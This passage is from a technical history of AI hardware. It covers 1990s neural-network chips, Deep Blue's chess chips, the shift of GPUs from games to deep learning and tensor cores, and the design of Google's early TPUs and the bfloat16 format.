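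A few customers did need results in far less than a second. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) mentions a particle-physics experiment that used CNAPS boards to decide which collisions to record. But such customers were too few to finance a new generation of chips every couple of years.

Training was a better reason to buy a fast machine, since it takes many passes through the data, but the commercial products often disappointed here as well. In *Special-Purpose Digital Hardware for Neural Networks* (1996), Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn tried a small problem on two of these products. Misra and Saha report that most of the training runs were either slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster.

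A small network can't fill a parallel machine. If each CNAPS processor handles one neuron, a layer with ten neurons leaves 54 of the 64 idle. Limited precision can also slow learning, because small corrections to the weights round to zero. One study that Misra and Saha cite found that training a simple network might need at least 12 bits, while ETANN's arithmetic was accurate to between four and six. Cornu and Ienne therefore proposed multiplying a machine's raw speed by its algorithmic efficiency, which accounts for how its hardware limits affect learning:

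```
real speed-up = raw speed-up × algorithmic efficiency
```

If a machine does each step ten times faster but needs four times as many steps, its efficiency is one quarter and it is only 2.5 times faster overall.

### Berkeley's vector processor

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the neighbouring International Computer Science Institute needed to train neural networks for speech recognition. In 1989 they began with the Ring Array Processor, a ring of standard signal-processing chips. They designed it for neural networks, although Hooker lists it among machines for logic programming. They then sketched a specialised training chip called HiPNeT-1, but because learning algorithms kept changing, by 1995 they had built a programmable vector processor, T0, instead.

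A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. T0's rows had up to 32 numbers, which its eight parallel multipliers processed in four cycles, so one instruction fetch was enough for 32 multiplications. At 40 megahertz, T0 could do 320 million multiplications per second, a fifth of the peak speed of CNAPS.

In return, T0 was easier to program for new tasks. It included a standard processor that could run the parts of a program that didn't fit into vectors, and its vector instructions weren't tied to any kind of neuron or learning rule. When the speech researchers changed their method, they wrote new software and kept the chip. They used it for several years on boards attached to ordinary workstations.

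Both T0 and CNAPS were programmable, but existing programs were easier to move to T0 because it read its data from a single shared memory, like an ordinary computer. Each CNAPS processor had only a few kilobytes of memory, and a programmer had to divide every task among the processors.

Makers of general-purpose chips soon adopted similar methods. In 1997, Intel added MMX instructions to its Pentium processors, one of which multiplied four pairs of 16-bit numbers at once. Buyers got these circuits in a computer they needed anyway. At an improvement of 50 percent a year, ordinary processors would have closed even a tenfold gap in less than six years.

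### Why the neural chips didn't sell

Hooker blames the lack of shared software, the cost of developing chips and the absence of a consumer market. The large number of competing designs supports the point about software. Computer Architecture Today names 12 neural computing products and prototypes missing from a 1988 list, including machines from Siemens, Philips, IBM and Intel. Code for one rarely ran on another, so none attracted enough programmers to build a large library.

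But few people had work for these chips in the first place, and poor software doesn't explain that. Bell Labs' digit-recognition networks were useful in the 1990s, and a descendant read bank cheques commercially from 1996. It ran on standard processors, which were fast enough for a network of that size. Useful networks were therefore small enough to do without special chips, and nobody had yet shown that much larger ones were worth training.

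Hooker would reply that researchers couldn't show this without suitable hardware. General-purpose processors were indeed unsuitable, but the neural chips of the time wouldn't have solved the problem. AlexNet, which made deep learning popular in 2012, had about 60 million weights. Storing them would have taken almost 6,000 ETANN chips, and ETANN's arithmetic was too imprecise for training. AlexNet also needed over a million labelled images, and no such collection existed in the 1990s. More flexible machines with large external memories, such as SYNAPSE-1, would have suited this research better, but researchers would still have lacked the data.

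The evidence therefore suggests that the main problem was a small market. It was small because large neural networks weren't yet useful and small ones ran well enough on ordinary processors. Faster general-purpose chips and incompatible software then made it hard for the few suppliers to survive until demand grew.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

Special-purpose chess hardware had no large market either, but Hooker notes that the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors. IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, described it in a 2002 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*.

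A chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards to find the move that gives the best result against good replies. Deep Blue divided this search between software and hardware. Software on a general-purpose computer, a 30-processor IBM RS/6000 SP, explored the first several moves. The computer passed the resulting positions to 480 chess chips, which searched roughly the last four or five moves, counting each player's move separately, and scored the final positions.

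Each chip had a circuit for every square of the board. Together, the 64 circuits computed which pieces could move where, and a control circuit selected the moves in a useful order, starting with captures. The evaluation circuits scored about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file or the safety of the king. Sometimes a quick calculation was enough to produce the score in one clock cycle. Otherwise, the chip scanned the board column by column, which took about ten more cycles.

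Each Deep Blue chess chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position, or 100 billion per second, to match one chip. The whole machine averaged 126 million positions per second during long searches in the 1997 match against Kasparov.

### What IBM could change between the matches

The designers could use software to adjust the importance of each pattern. The main computer loaded about 8,000 values into the chips and could change them at the start of each search. The team could also change the opening moves, the time spent on each decision and the rules for searching some lines more deeply than others, though these rules applied only to the part of the search that ran in software.

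Deep Blue's chips examined nearly all the positions in its search. If each additional move multiplies the number of positions by six, a typical value for an efficient full search, the last four moves contain more than 99.9 percent of the positions. The chips examined these by rules that the designers had fixed before manufacture.

The Deep Blue team needed a new chip to make the computer recognise new patterns. The first version had taken three years to design. It arrived in September 1995 with several faults, and corrected chips came in January 1996, a month before the first match. For the rematch, the team designed another version, with about 8,000 patterns instead of 6,400. Some of the new patterns addressed weaknesses the team had noticed in the games against Kasparov. The new chip was also faster and could detect repeated positions, which lead to a draw.

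The designers had left one way to change the chips' behaviour without replacing them. Each chip could connect to an external FPGA that would add new terms to the evaluation or control the search differently, but the team ran out of time to use this feature.

IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the match and never sold it, so its commercial return came from publicity. The project would have ended for lack of customers even if no other program had caught up.

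### Chess programs on ordinary computers

Later programs played at a similar level while examining far fewer positions:

| Program | Hardware | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 chess chips | 126 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | Multiprocessor PC | About 3 million | Drew 3–3 with Kasparov |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | PC with two dual-core processors | About 8 million | Beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 |
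| Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | Mobile phone | Under 20,000 | Won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points from 10 games |

Six-game matches are too short to measure strength precisely, and Pocket Fritz's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov. Still, its results corresponded to a rating of about 2,900, above Kasparov's peak, although it examined over 6,000 times fewer positions per second than Deep Blue.

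Faster processors alone wouldn't have enabled a PC program to beat the world champion by 2006. In 1997, a good PC program searched roughly 200,000 positions per second. If that speed had improved by 50 percent a year, it would have taken 16 years to reach Deep Blue's average. Deep Fritz beat the champion after nine years, with one-sixteenth of Deep Blue's average speed.

Better search methods made up the difference. One, called null-move pruning, tests what would happen if a player skipped a turn. If the player's position would still be very good, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching that line. Other methods search less promising moves to a smaller depth. Suppose these techniques reduce the growth per move from a factor of six to a factor of three:

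```
Deep Blue:   126 million × 180 seconds = 23 billion positions  ≈ 6^13
Deep Fritz:    8 million × 180 seconds = 1.4 billion positions ≈ 3^19
```

In three minutes, the slower program looks about 19 moves ahead instead of 13, though it sometimes misses a good move in a line it abandoned. Making Deep Blue's chips ten times faster would have added little more than one move to its search. Programmers could test new pruning rules in thousands of games overnight and keep the rules that helped, whereas Deep Blue's designers would have needed new chips to change the rules for the last few moves of its search.

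Specialised hardware could still win in 2005, when Hydra, a cluster of PCs with chess circuits on FPGAs, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½. Its designers could change those circuits, but they had to compete with programs that many more people were improving on ordinary computers.

The way chess programs evaluate positions changed even more than the way they search. In 2020, the open-source program Stockfish replaced most of its handwritten scoring rules with a small neural network. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of repeating it, and an ordinary processor can do the remaining short-integer arithmetic with its SIMD instructions. Stockfish then examined fewer positions per second but played much better. Users got the new evaluation by downloading an update. Deep Blue's circuits were built to recognise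 8,000 patterns and could not have been used for it.

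## How graphics processors became AI hardware

The neural chips of the 1990s had too few buyers to pay for their development. Graphics chips had millions of buyers, who wanted better-looking games, and researchers later found that the same chips were good at training neural networks.

### From fixed circuits to programs

To draw a 3D scene, a computer treats every object as a set of triangles. It works out where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen, which pixels the triangle covers, and what colour each pixel should be. Placing one corner means multiplying a four-by-four matrix by four numbers. With 100,000 corners and 60 frames a second, this step alone takes 96 million multiplications per second. Few of these calculations depend on one another, so a chip can do many at the same time.

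At first, only professional users could afford special hardware for 3D graphics. Evans and Sutherland, a company founded in 1968, built flight-simulator machines that filled several racks, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* by Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), who have all worked for NVIDIA. Once chips became cheap enough for home computers, over 60 companies formed to sell 3D graphics for PCs, including NVIDIA. In 1999, NVIDIA's GeForce 256 became the first chip to do both the corner and the pixel calculations, and the company called it a GPU.

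The GeForce 256 did these steps in a fixed order. A game could change the settings but not the calculation. ACM SIGGRAPH's *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025) explains that early designers hardwired the steps to get high frame rates from limited memory and power.

Game developers soon wanted effects that fixed circuits couldn't produce, so NVIDIA made the stages programmable one at a time. In 2001, the GeForce 3 ran a short program, called a shader, for every corner. A year later, the GeForce FX did the same for every pixel. In 2006, the G80 chip replaced the separate corner and pixel units with one kind of processor, which could also run non-graphics programs written in CUDA.

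Some scientists had started earlier, because a GeForce 6 could do 108 billion operations per second when a CPU could do 8 billion. But they had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing images. They supplied the input as a texture, the image that a game paints onto a triangle, and read the answer from the colours of the pixels.

### Why the cards were cheap

By the time AI researchers needed GPUs, game sales had paid for the designs. If a graphics chip cost $100 million to develop and sold on five million cards, development would add $20 to the cost of each card. If the only buyers had been a thousand neural-network researchers buying one card each, it would have added $100,000. In fact, researchers could buy a GTX 580, a fast card from 2010, for about $500.

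The GPUs that researchers ended up using for neural networks were designed only partly with games in mind, so Hooker is only partly right to call their use a fluke. NVIDIA was deliberately looking for customers outside games, even if neural networks weren't yet an obvious choice. Dally, then at Stanford, began advising the company in 2003 on how to adapt GPUs using ideas from two research processors, Imagine and Merrimac. In 2004, NVIDIA hired Ian Buck, who had developed a programming language for Merrimac and went on to lead the work on CUDA. The company also paid universities to teach parallel programming.

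### The wheel of reincarnation

Designers had seen special-purpose graphics hardware become more general long before the GPU. In *On the Design of Display Processors* (1968), T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described trying to design a processor for a computer display. They started with a simple scheme and kept adding commands until the processor resembled a complete computer with some graphics features. Then they felt they needed a second processor to assist it, and that one started to grow too. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation" and escaped it by putting general computing power in the main computer, where every program could use it.

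GPUs went through the first half of this cycle between 1999 and 2006, becoming general-purpose parallel processors. Unlike Myer and Sutherland, NVIDIA had little reason to stop adding to them, because each addition brought in more customers. The second half began in 2017, when the company added fixed circuits for neural networks.

### Neural networks on game cards

Neural networks suited early GPUs better than many other learning methods. In 2005, researchers comparing the options rejected decision trees and support vector machines, both popular ways to classify data, because these methods had to access memory too often.

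Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, used a GPU to run networks that recognise characters. They also rearranged the sliding sums of convolution into a matrix multiplication. Take a row of four pixels with values 1, 3, 2 and 4, and two weights, 2 and 1:

```
sliding:        2×1 + 1×3 = 5      2×3 + 1×2 = 8      2×2 + 1×4 = 8

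as matrices:    | 1  3 |   | 2 |   | 5 |
                | 3  2 | × | 1 | = | 8 |
                | 2  4 |           | 8 |
```

The matrix stores some pixels twice, but any fast matrix program can do the work. On a CPU, this change and a good matrix library made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster than the original code. The GPU version, which still relied on pixel shaders, was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, so it was only about a third faster than the improved CPU version.

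Newer cards and CUDA widened the gap. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They used an NVIDIA GTX 280 with 240 small cores and compared it with a dual-core CPU running a highly optimised matrix library. The table shows how long each took to process a million examples:

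| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9× |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2× |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0× |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6× |

The largest speed-ups are partly due to the CPU's time rising faster than the number of weights. From the second row to the third, the number of weights rises about 9-fold and the GPU's time 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time rises 31-fold. If the CPU's time had risen only in proportion to the number of weights, the GPU would have been about 19 times faster than the CPU instead of 68 times.

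Copying data to and from the card could also take up most of the running time. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent of that. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card during training. This let them train a network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. The recent deep belief networks they list for comparison had at most 3.8 million weights. In the same year, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a speed-up of about a hundred times for convolutional networks in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, enough to train them on high-resolution photographs.

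Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the GTX 280 to test whether a plain network, trained with a decades-old method, could do as well as more complicated ones if it was large enough and trained for long enough. Few people had tried this. Researchers had instead been adding special structures or a separate stage of pre-training. Cireşan's team trained five plain networks, with 1.3 to 12 million weights. They slightly distorted the handwritten digits before each pass, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

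The best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. That difference is too small to prove that the plain network was better, but the network at least matched much more complicated designs.

The GPU ran the training steps 40 times faster than a CPU. Training all five networks took 15 days and could have taken nearly 20 months on the CPU. This example supports Hooker's argument better than capsule networks do, because slow hardware had discouraged people from testing an idea that turned out to work.

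*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) described AlexNet, a neural network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained on two GTX 580 graphics cards in five to six days. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the neurons on each and let the two halves exchange data only in certain layers. A variant of the network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows. All five guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

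AlexNet needed both graphics cards and a large set of labelled images. Dally, Keckler and Kirk argue that fast hardware was the missing ingredient in deep learning, since the main algorithms and large datasets existed by 2005. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that researchers had only recently become able to collect millions of labelled images.

### More experiments for a small group

A small group could train a network like AlexNet on $1,000 worth of graphics cards. At five and a half days per run, one pair of cards could complete 50 runs in nine months. On a CPU 40 times slower, each run would take 220 days, and 50 runs would take 30 years.

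Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any of AlexNet's five convolutional layers made its results worse. Training a larger network on two graphics cards lowered the error rate for the top answer by 1.7 percentage points, compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. Adjusting each neuron's output according to the outputs of neighbouring neurons lowered the error rate by another 1.4 points. Finding and measuring improvements of this size takes many training runs.

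Krizhevsky and colleagues also saved time through software, by using an activation function called ReLU. In a test on small images, a network with ReLU learned six times faster than one with an older function, tanh. They doubted that they could have experimented with such large networks without ReLU.

Large companies could use many CPUs instead. Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. Hooker says a later repeat used four GPUs, while Dally, Keckler and Kirk say it used 48. At $500 a card, even 48 would have cost only $24,000.

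### Tensor cores

Before 2017, GPUs multiplied matrices mostly through a long series of individual multiply-and-add steps. That year, NVIDIA's V100 added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply four-by-four matrices. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 4,096 individual steps but only 64 of the V100's matrix instructions. With 16-bit numbers, the V100 could do 125 trillion operations per second, compared with 21 trillion for the previous generation.

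Later generations added more number formats, most of them shorter:

| Generation | Main additions to the tensor cores |
|---|---|
| Volta, 2017 | 16-bit floating point |
| Turing, 2018 | 8-bit integers |
| Ampere, 2020 | bfloat16; TF32, a 19-bit format; skipping zeros |
| Hopper, 2022 | 8-bit floating point |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 6-bit and 4-bit floating point |

Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, puts the idea behind Dally's experimental four-bit chip into a commercial product. Without its sign, each number can be only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole matrix has one more. With a scale factor of 2, four of the weights in a group might become:

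```
original weight:        0.9     −2.6     5.2     12
divided by 2:           0.45    −1.3     2.6      6
nearest 4-bit value:    0.5     −1.5     3        6
multiplied by 2:        1       −3       6       12
```

A weight takes 4.5 bits on average, including its share of the group's scale factor. NVIDIA reports that accuracy is often within about one percent of 8-bit floating point.

Dally, Keckler and Kirk report that the inference speed of a single GPU rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020. In that comparison, the old chip used 32-bit numbers, while the new one used 8-bit numbers and skipped zeros. Skipping zeros doubles the speed, as does moving from 16 to 8 bits, so the gain was about 80-fold for a network that uses 16-bit numbers and has no zeros to skip.

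### How much of a GPU's speed now depends on them

NVIDIA advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, its newest GPU, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros. The table gives its speeds without skipping:

| Number format on Rubin | Trillion operations per second | Relative to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | 35,000 | 269× |
| 8-bit floating point | 17,500 | 135× |
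| 16-bit floating point | 4,000 | 31× |
| TF32 | 2,000 | 15× |
| 32-bit floating point, without tensor cores | 130 | 1× |

Much of the 269-fold gap comes from using shorter numbers. TF32 covers the same range as a 32-bit number with less precision, so its 15-fold gap better indicates how much the matrix circuits contribute. On a 2016 NVIDIA GPU without tensor cores, 16-bit floating-point arithmetic was only twice as fast as 32-bit, compared with 31 times as fast on Rubin.

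By Amdahl's law, a small amount of work done outside the tensor cores can now take up most of a program's running time. Suppose 99 percent of a program's operations use 4-bit numbers on Rubin's tensor cores and 1 percent use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If the two don't overlap, that 1 percent takes 73 percent of the time.

Matrix multiplication also needs new code to reach these speeds. The cloud company Together AI ran its Blackwell kernels on Rubin and reached only 42 percent of the chip's limit with 4-bit numbers, because the kernels supplied data to the tensor cores too slowly. Retuning the kernels raised the speed to over 22,000 trillion operations per second, or 63 percent of NVIDIA's figure.

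### What GPUs have given up

NVIDIA has made some other kinds of arithmetic slower. The B200 and its successor, the B300, have the same number of transistors and almost the same design, so comparing them shows what the company was willing to sacrifice. The figures, in trillions of operations per second, come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* and, for Rubin, from Tom's Hardware's later coverage:

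| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| 8-bit integers | 4,500 | 319 | 250 |
| 64-bit floating point | 40 | 1.39 | 33 |

The change also affects AI programs. Turing's tensor cores could do 260 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second in 2018, slightly more than Rubin can. Anyone with a model tuned for 8-bit integers has to convert it to a floating-point format to get Rubin's full speed.

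Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. In 2021, Dally, Keckler and Kirk expected GPUs' 64-bit speed to keep growing by roughly 35 percent a year, with some slowing. At that rate, the A100's 19.5 trillion operations per second in 2020 would have grown to about 118 trillion by 2026, over three times what Rubin offers.

NVIDIA instead emulates 64-bit arithmetic, building each long multiplication out of short ones on the tensor cores, as a person might work out 47 × 36 as 40×30 + 40×6 + 7×30 + 7×6. This lets Rubin do 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but only in matrix multiplication. TechBriefly (2026) reports an estimate by AMD's Malaya that 60 to 70 percent of scientific workloads would gain little. NVIDIA's Ernst replied that memory bandwidth often limits real programs anyway.

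The roofline formula supports Ernst's reply for Rubin but not for the B300. According to Dally, Keckler and Kirk, a typical scientific program needs 1 to 4 bytes from memory per 64-bit operation. The B200 and B300 both read 8 terabytes per second, enough for 2 to 8 trillion such operations per second. The B200 can easily do that many, but the B300 can do only 1.39 trillion. Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes per second, enough for 4.8 to 19.2 trillion, which is below its limit of 33 trillion. Rubin could therefore run these programs 2.4 times as fast as the B200, even though its peak speed is lower.

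Rubin's ordinary 32-bit units are also about 12 times as fast as those of a 2016 GPU, although Rubin is a much larger chip. Programmers can still use CUDA to write simulations, image-processing programs and new kinds of network for it. Rubin is a poor choice for programs with many unpredictable branches, but so were GPUs before tensor cores. Raina and colleagues explained in 2009 that GPUs devote more of their transistors to arithmetic and fewer to caches and control than CPUs do.

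A data-centre GPU can therefore still run general-purpose programs, but most of its peak speed is available only for AI-style matrix multiplication. NVIDIA is now also adding separate chips for parts of the work, as Myer and Sutherland did. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a system that combines Rubin with an inference chip called Groq 3.

In 2009, AI researchers could use a chip that gamers had paid for because both groups needed fast 32-bit arithmetic. Scientists can now use chips designed mainly for AI companies, but they have less use for 4-bit arithmetic than those companies do. They also need 64-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA sometimes builds GPUs with hardly any of it, such as the B300.

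## Google's Tensor Processing Units

NVIDIA added matrix circuits to a product that already had millions of buyers. Google had no such product, but by 2013 it expected to run neural networks for hundreds of millions of people, which was enough work to justify the cost of its own chip. It has since developed eight generations of TPUs and published details of the workloads many of them ran. This history shows how specialised a chip can be when its workload keeps changing.

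### Three minutes of speech a day

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006. They decided against it, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), because few programs could use it and the company's data centres had enough spare capacity to run those programs almost for free. In the break-even rule, W was close to zero, so no chip could have repaid its development cost.

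Google changed its mind in 2013 after forecasting that running neural networks for speech recognition on ordinary processors would require it to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Gartenberg (2024) that this was "back-of-the-napkin math" for hundreds of millions of users.

Google bought GPUs for training and started an urgent project to design an inference chip with ten times a GPU's performance per dollar. The team began with FPGAs but abandoned them because they couldn't compete with the GPUs of the time. It then designed, verified, built and installed an ASIC in 15 months, about half the time Hooker gives for a typical chip.

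The team saved time by keeping the chip simple. The TPU sat on a card that plugged into an existing server, and the server's CPU sent it instructions, so it didn't need to fetch its own. The designers left out circuits for skipping zeros, many energy-saving features and an interface for faster memory, although that memory would have roughly tripled the chip's speed.

### Inside the first TPU

The main part of the chip is a systolic array of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add units. At 700 million cycles per second, these 65,536 units can do 92 trillion operations per second. They multiply 8-bit integers. Google trained its networks in floating point, so software then converts the weights to integers, a step called quantisation. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

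The TPU has about a dozen instructions. The five main ones read inputs from the server, read weights from DRAM, multiply matrices, apply a function such as ReLU, and send the results back. If 200 inputs pass through the array together, one multiply instruction starts 13 million multiply-and-add steps, compared with 64 for a matrix instruction on NVIDIA's V100.

The designers also omitted caches, branch prediction, instruction reordering and switching between threads. Control circuits take up 2 percent of the chip, compared with 30 percent for arithmetic and 37 percent for data storage. The omitted features would have raised average speed but made it harder to predict how long a particular request would take. Google cared about the slowest requests because people use a service less when it responds slowly.

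### Six programs from Google's data centres

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six programs that represented 95 percent of the chip's workload in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit uses all the outputs of the previous layer. Two were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. The last two were convolutional networks, one of which came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go.

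They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on NVIDIA's K80 card, both of which Google used in its data centres in 2015:

| Network | Share of TPU use | Uses of each weight per read | Trillion operations per second on the TPU | Speed relative to CPU | Speed relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron 1 | 61% for both | 200 | 12.3 | 41× | 16.7× |
| Perceptron 2 | | 168 | 9.7 | 18.5× | 60× |
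| Recurrent 1 | 29% for both | 64 | 3.7 | 3.5× | 8× |
| Recurrent 2 | | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2× | 1× |
| Convolutional 1 | 5% for both | 2,888 | 86.0 | 40.3× | 25.4× |
| Convolutional 2 | | 1,750 | 14.1 | 71× | 26.3× |

The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, with each network weighted by how much Google used it. But one of the recurrent networks ran no faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

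Memory bandwidth limited the speed of both the perceptrons and the recurrent networks. The first perceptron uses each one-byte weight for 200 multiply-and-add steps, or 400 operations. With a memory bandwidth of 34 gigabytes per second, the roofline formula gives a maximum speed of 13.6 trillion operations per second, about 15 percent of the TPU's peak. The TPU was still much faster than the other chips because its multipliers were cheap enough that Google could leave most of them idle.

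The GPU's speed also depended on the response-time limit. Google required 99 percent of the first perceptron's requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. To meet this limit, the GPU had to process inputs in groups of 16, at 13,461 inputs per second. In groups of 64, it took 8.3 milliseconds but handled 36,465 per second. A slightly looser limit would therefore have cut the TPU's lead on this program from about 17 times to less than eight.

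The paper's best-known energy figure, 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, excludes the power used by the server that holds the accelerator. With the whole server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU. Google used the larger figures to justify the project, which makes sense for a company that already has the servers. The smaller figures are more relevant to a company that has to install new servers for its accelerators. The TPU also wasted power when it wasn't busy, drawing 88 percent of its full-load power at 10 percent load.

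### The age of the comparison chips

When the paper appeared in 2017, NVIDIA's Kepler design, on which the K80 was based, was two generations old. The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* called the comparison not quite fair to GPUs, and NVIDIA's Ian Buck said the company had designed Kepler in 2009. TOP500's *Google Reveals Technical Specs and Business Rationale for TPU Processor* added that the K80 was meant for scientific computing and training, while NVIDIA's newer P4 and P40 had 8-bit arithmetic for inference.

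Jouppi and colleagues chose chips that Google could install in 2015, which excluded the P40, a newer GPU. The P40 had a peak rate of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts, while the TPU had a peak of 92 trillion at a rated 75 watts. The TPU therefore had more than six times the P40's peak rate per watt, though it averaged only 23 percent of its own peak on the six programs. Jouppi and colleagues also argued that it would be fairer to compare a newer GPU with a newer TPU that had better memory.

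The comparison also favored the TPU because it used 8-bit integers while the CPU ran the networks in floating point. When Google's programmers converted one network to 8-bit integers on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in work per watt, excluding the host server, would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

The results support Google's decision to build the chip, since the company had to choose among the hardware available in 2015. They are weaker evidence about specialised chips in general, because NVIDIA soon added support for short integers and matrix circuits to its GPUs.

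### Why the first TPU couldn't train

Training begins with the same forward pass as inference, but this pass is less than a third of the computation. The chip then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights.

The first TPU treated weights as read-only, and its 8-bit integers were too coarse for the small adjustments made in training. Suppose a weight can take values 0.01 apart, and each training step should raise it by 0.001. If the chip rounds to the nearest value after every step, the weight will never change, although it should have risen by 0.1 after 100 steps. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which can take up ten times as much memory as the weights. Chips that train one network together must also keep synchronizing its weights, whereas chips can handle separate inference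 requests independently.

Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that in late 2014, while the first TPU was being made, Google realised that a shortage of training capacity was limiting how many models it could produce. A single chip of the second generation would have needed 2 to 16 months to train one of Google's production networks. The team therefore designed a supercomputer, with links built into each chip so that 256 of them could work together:

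| | TPU v1, 2015 | TPU v2, 2017 | TPU v3, 2018 | TPU v4, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can train networks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matrix arrays | One, 256 by 256 | Two, 128 by 128 | Four, 128 by 128 | Eight, 128 by 128 |
| Number format for matrices | 8-bit integers | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 and 8-bit integers |
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 92 | 46 | 123 | 275 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 34 | About 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
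| Largest machine | Single chips | 256 chips | 1,024 chips | 4,096 chips |

The designers of TPU v2 tried to invent no more than necessary. They started with a vector processor, which engineers already knew how to write compilers for, and added matrix arrays. Berkeley's researchers had also chosen a vector processor when learning algorithms kept changing. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team* describes how the team separated goals the chip had to meet extremely well, such as speed across many chips, from features that only had to work.

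Google's engineers replaced the single large multiplier array with smaller ones because many neural network layers don't fill a large one. Four 128 by 128 arrays take up about the same chip area as one 256 by 256 array, but in simulations of convolutional networks they kept 37 to 48 percent of their multipliers busy, compared with 22 to 30 percent for the larger array.

Batch normalisation was published in early 2015, while Google's engineers were still designing the chip. It rescales the values in a layer so that their average is zero and their standard deviation is one, turning 2, 4 and 6 into about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The method could make training up to 14 times faster, but it required many operations that a matrix array can't do. The engineers made the vector unit eight times wider and added an instruction for the inverse square root. If the method had appeared after the design was sent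 for manufacture, Google would have had to run it on a much weaker vector unit or wait for the next chip.

### bfloat16

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. Google's bfloat16 format keeps all eight exponent bits of a 32-bit number but shortens the fraction:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
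|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8 | 23 | About 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| Standard 16-bit floating point | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | About 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |

The standard 16-bit format rounds a correction of one billionth to zero, whereas bfloat16 can store it to two or three digits. Programmers using the standard format can avoid the problem by multiplying the error by a large number before the backward pass and dividing afterwards, but this complicates training, and bfloat16 makes it unnecessary. However, adding 0.001 to 1 in bfloat16 gives 1, so the TPU multiplies bfloat16 numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits.

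Jouppi explains that the bfloat16 format began in software, where Google's programs saved storage space by cutting off the last 16 bits of 32-bit numbers. Google had in effect tested the format on years of real training before building a circuit for it. The chip's designers realised that the multipliers could work directly with these shortened numbers and match the existing software's results. Researchers could then move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs without retuning it. The shorter fraction also halved the multiplier's size and energy use compared with the standard 16-bit format.

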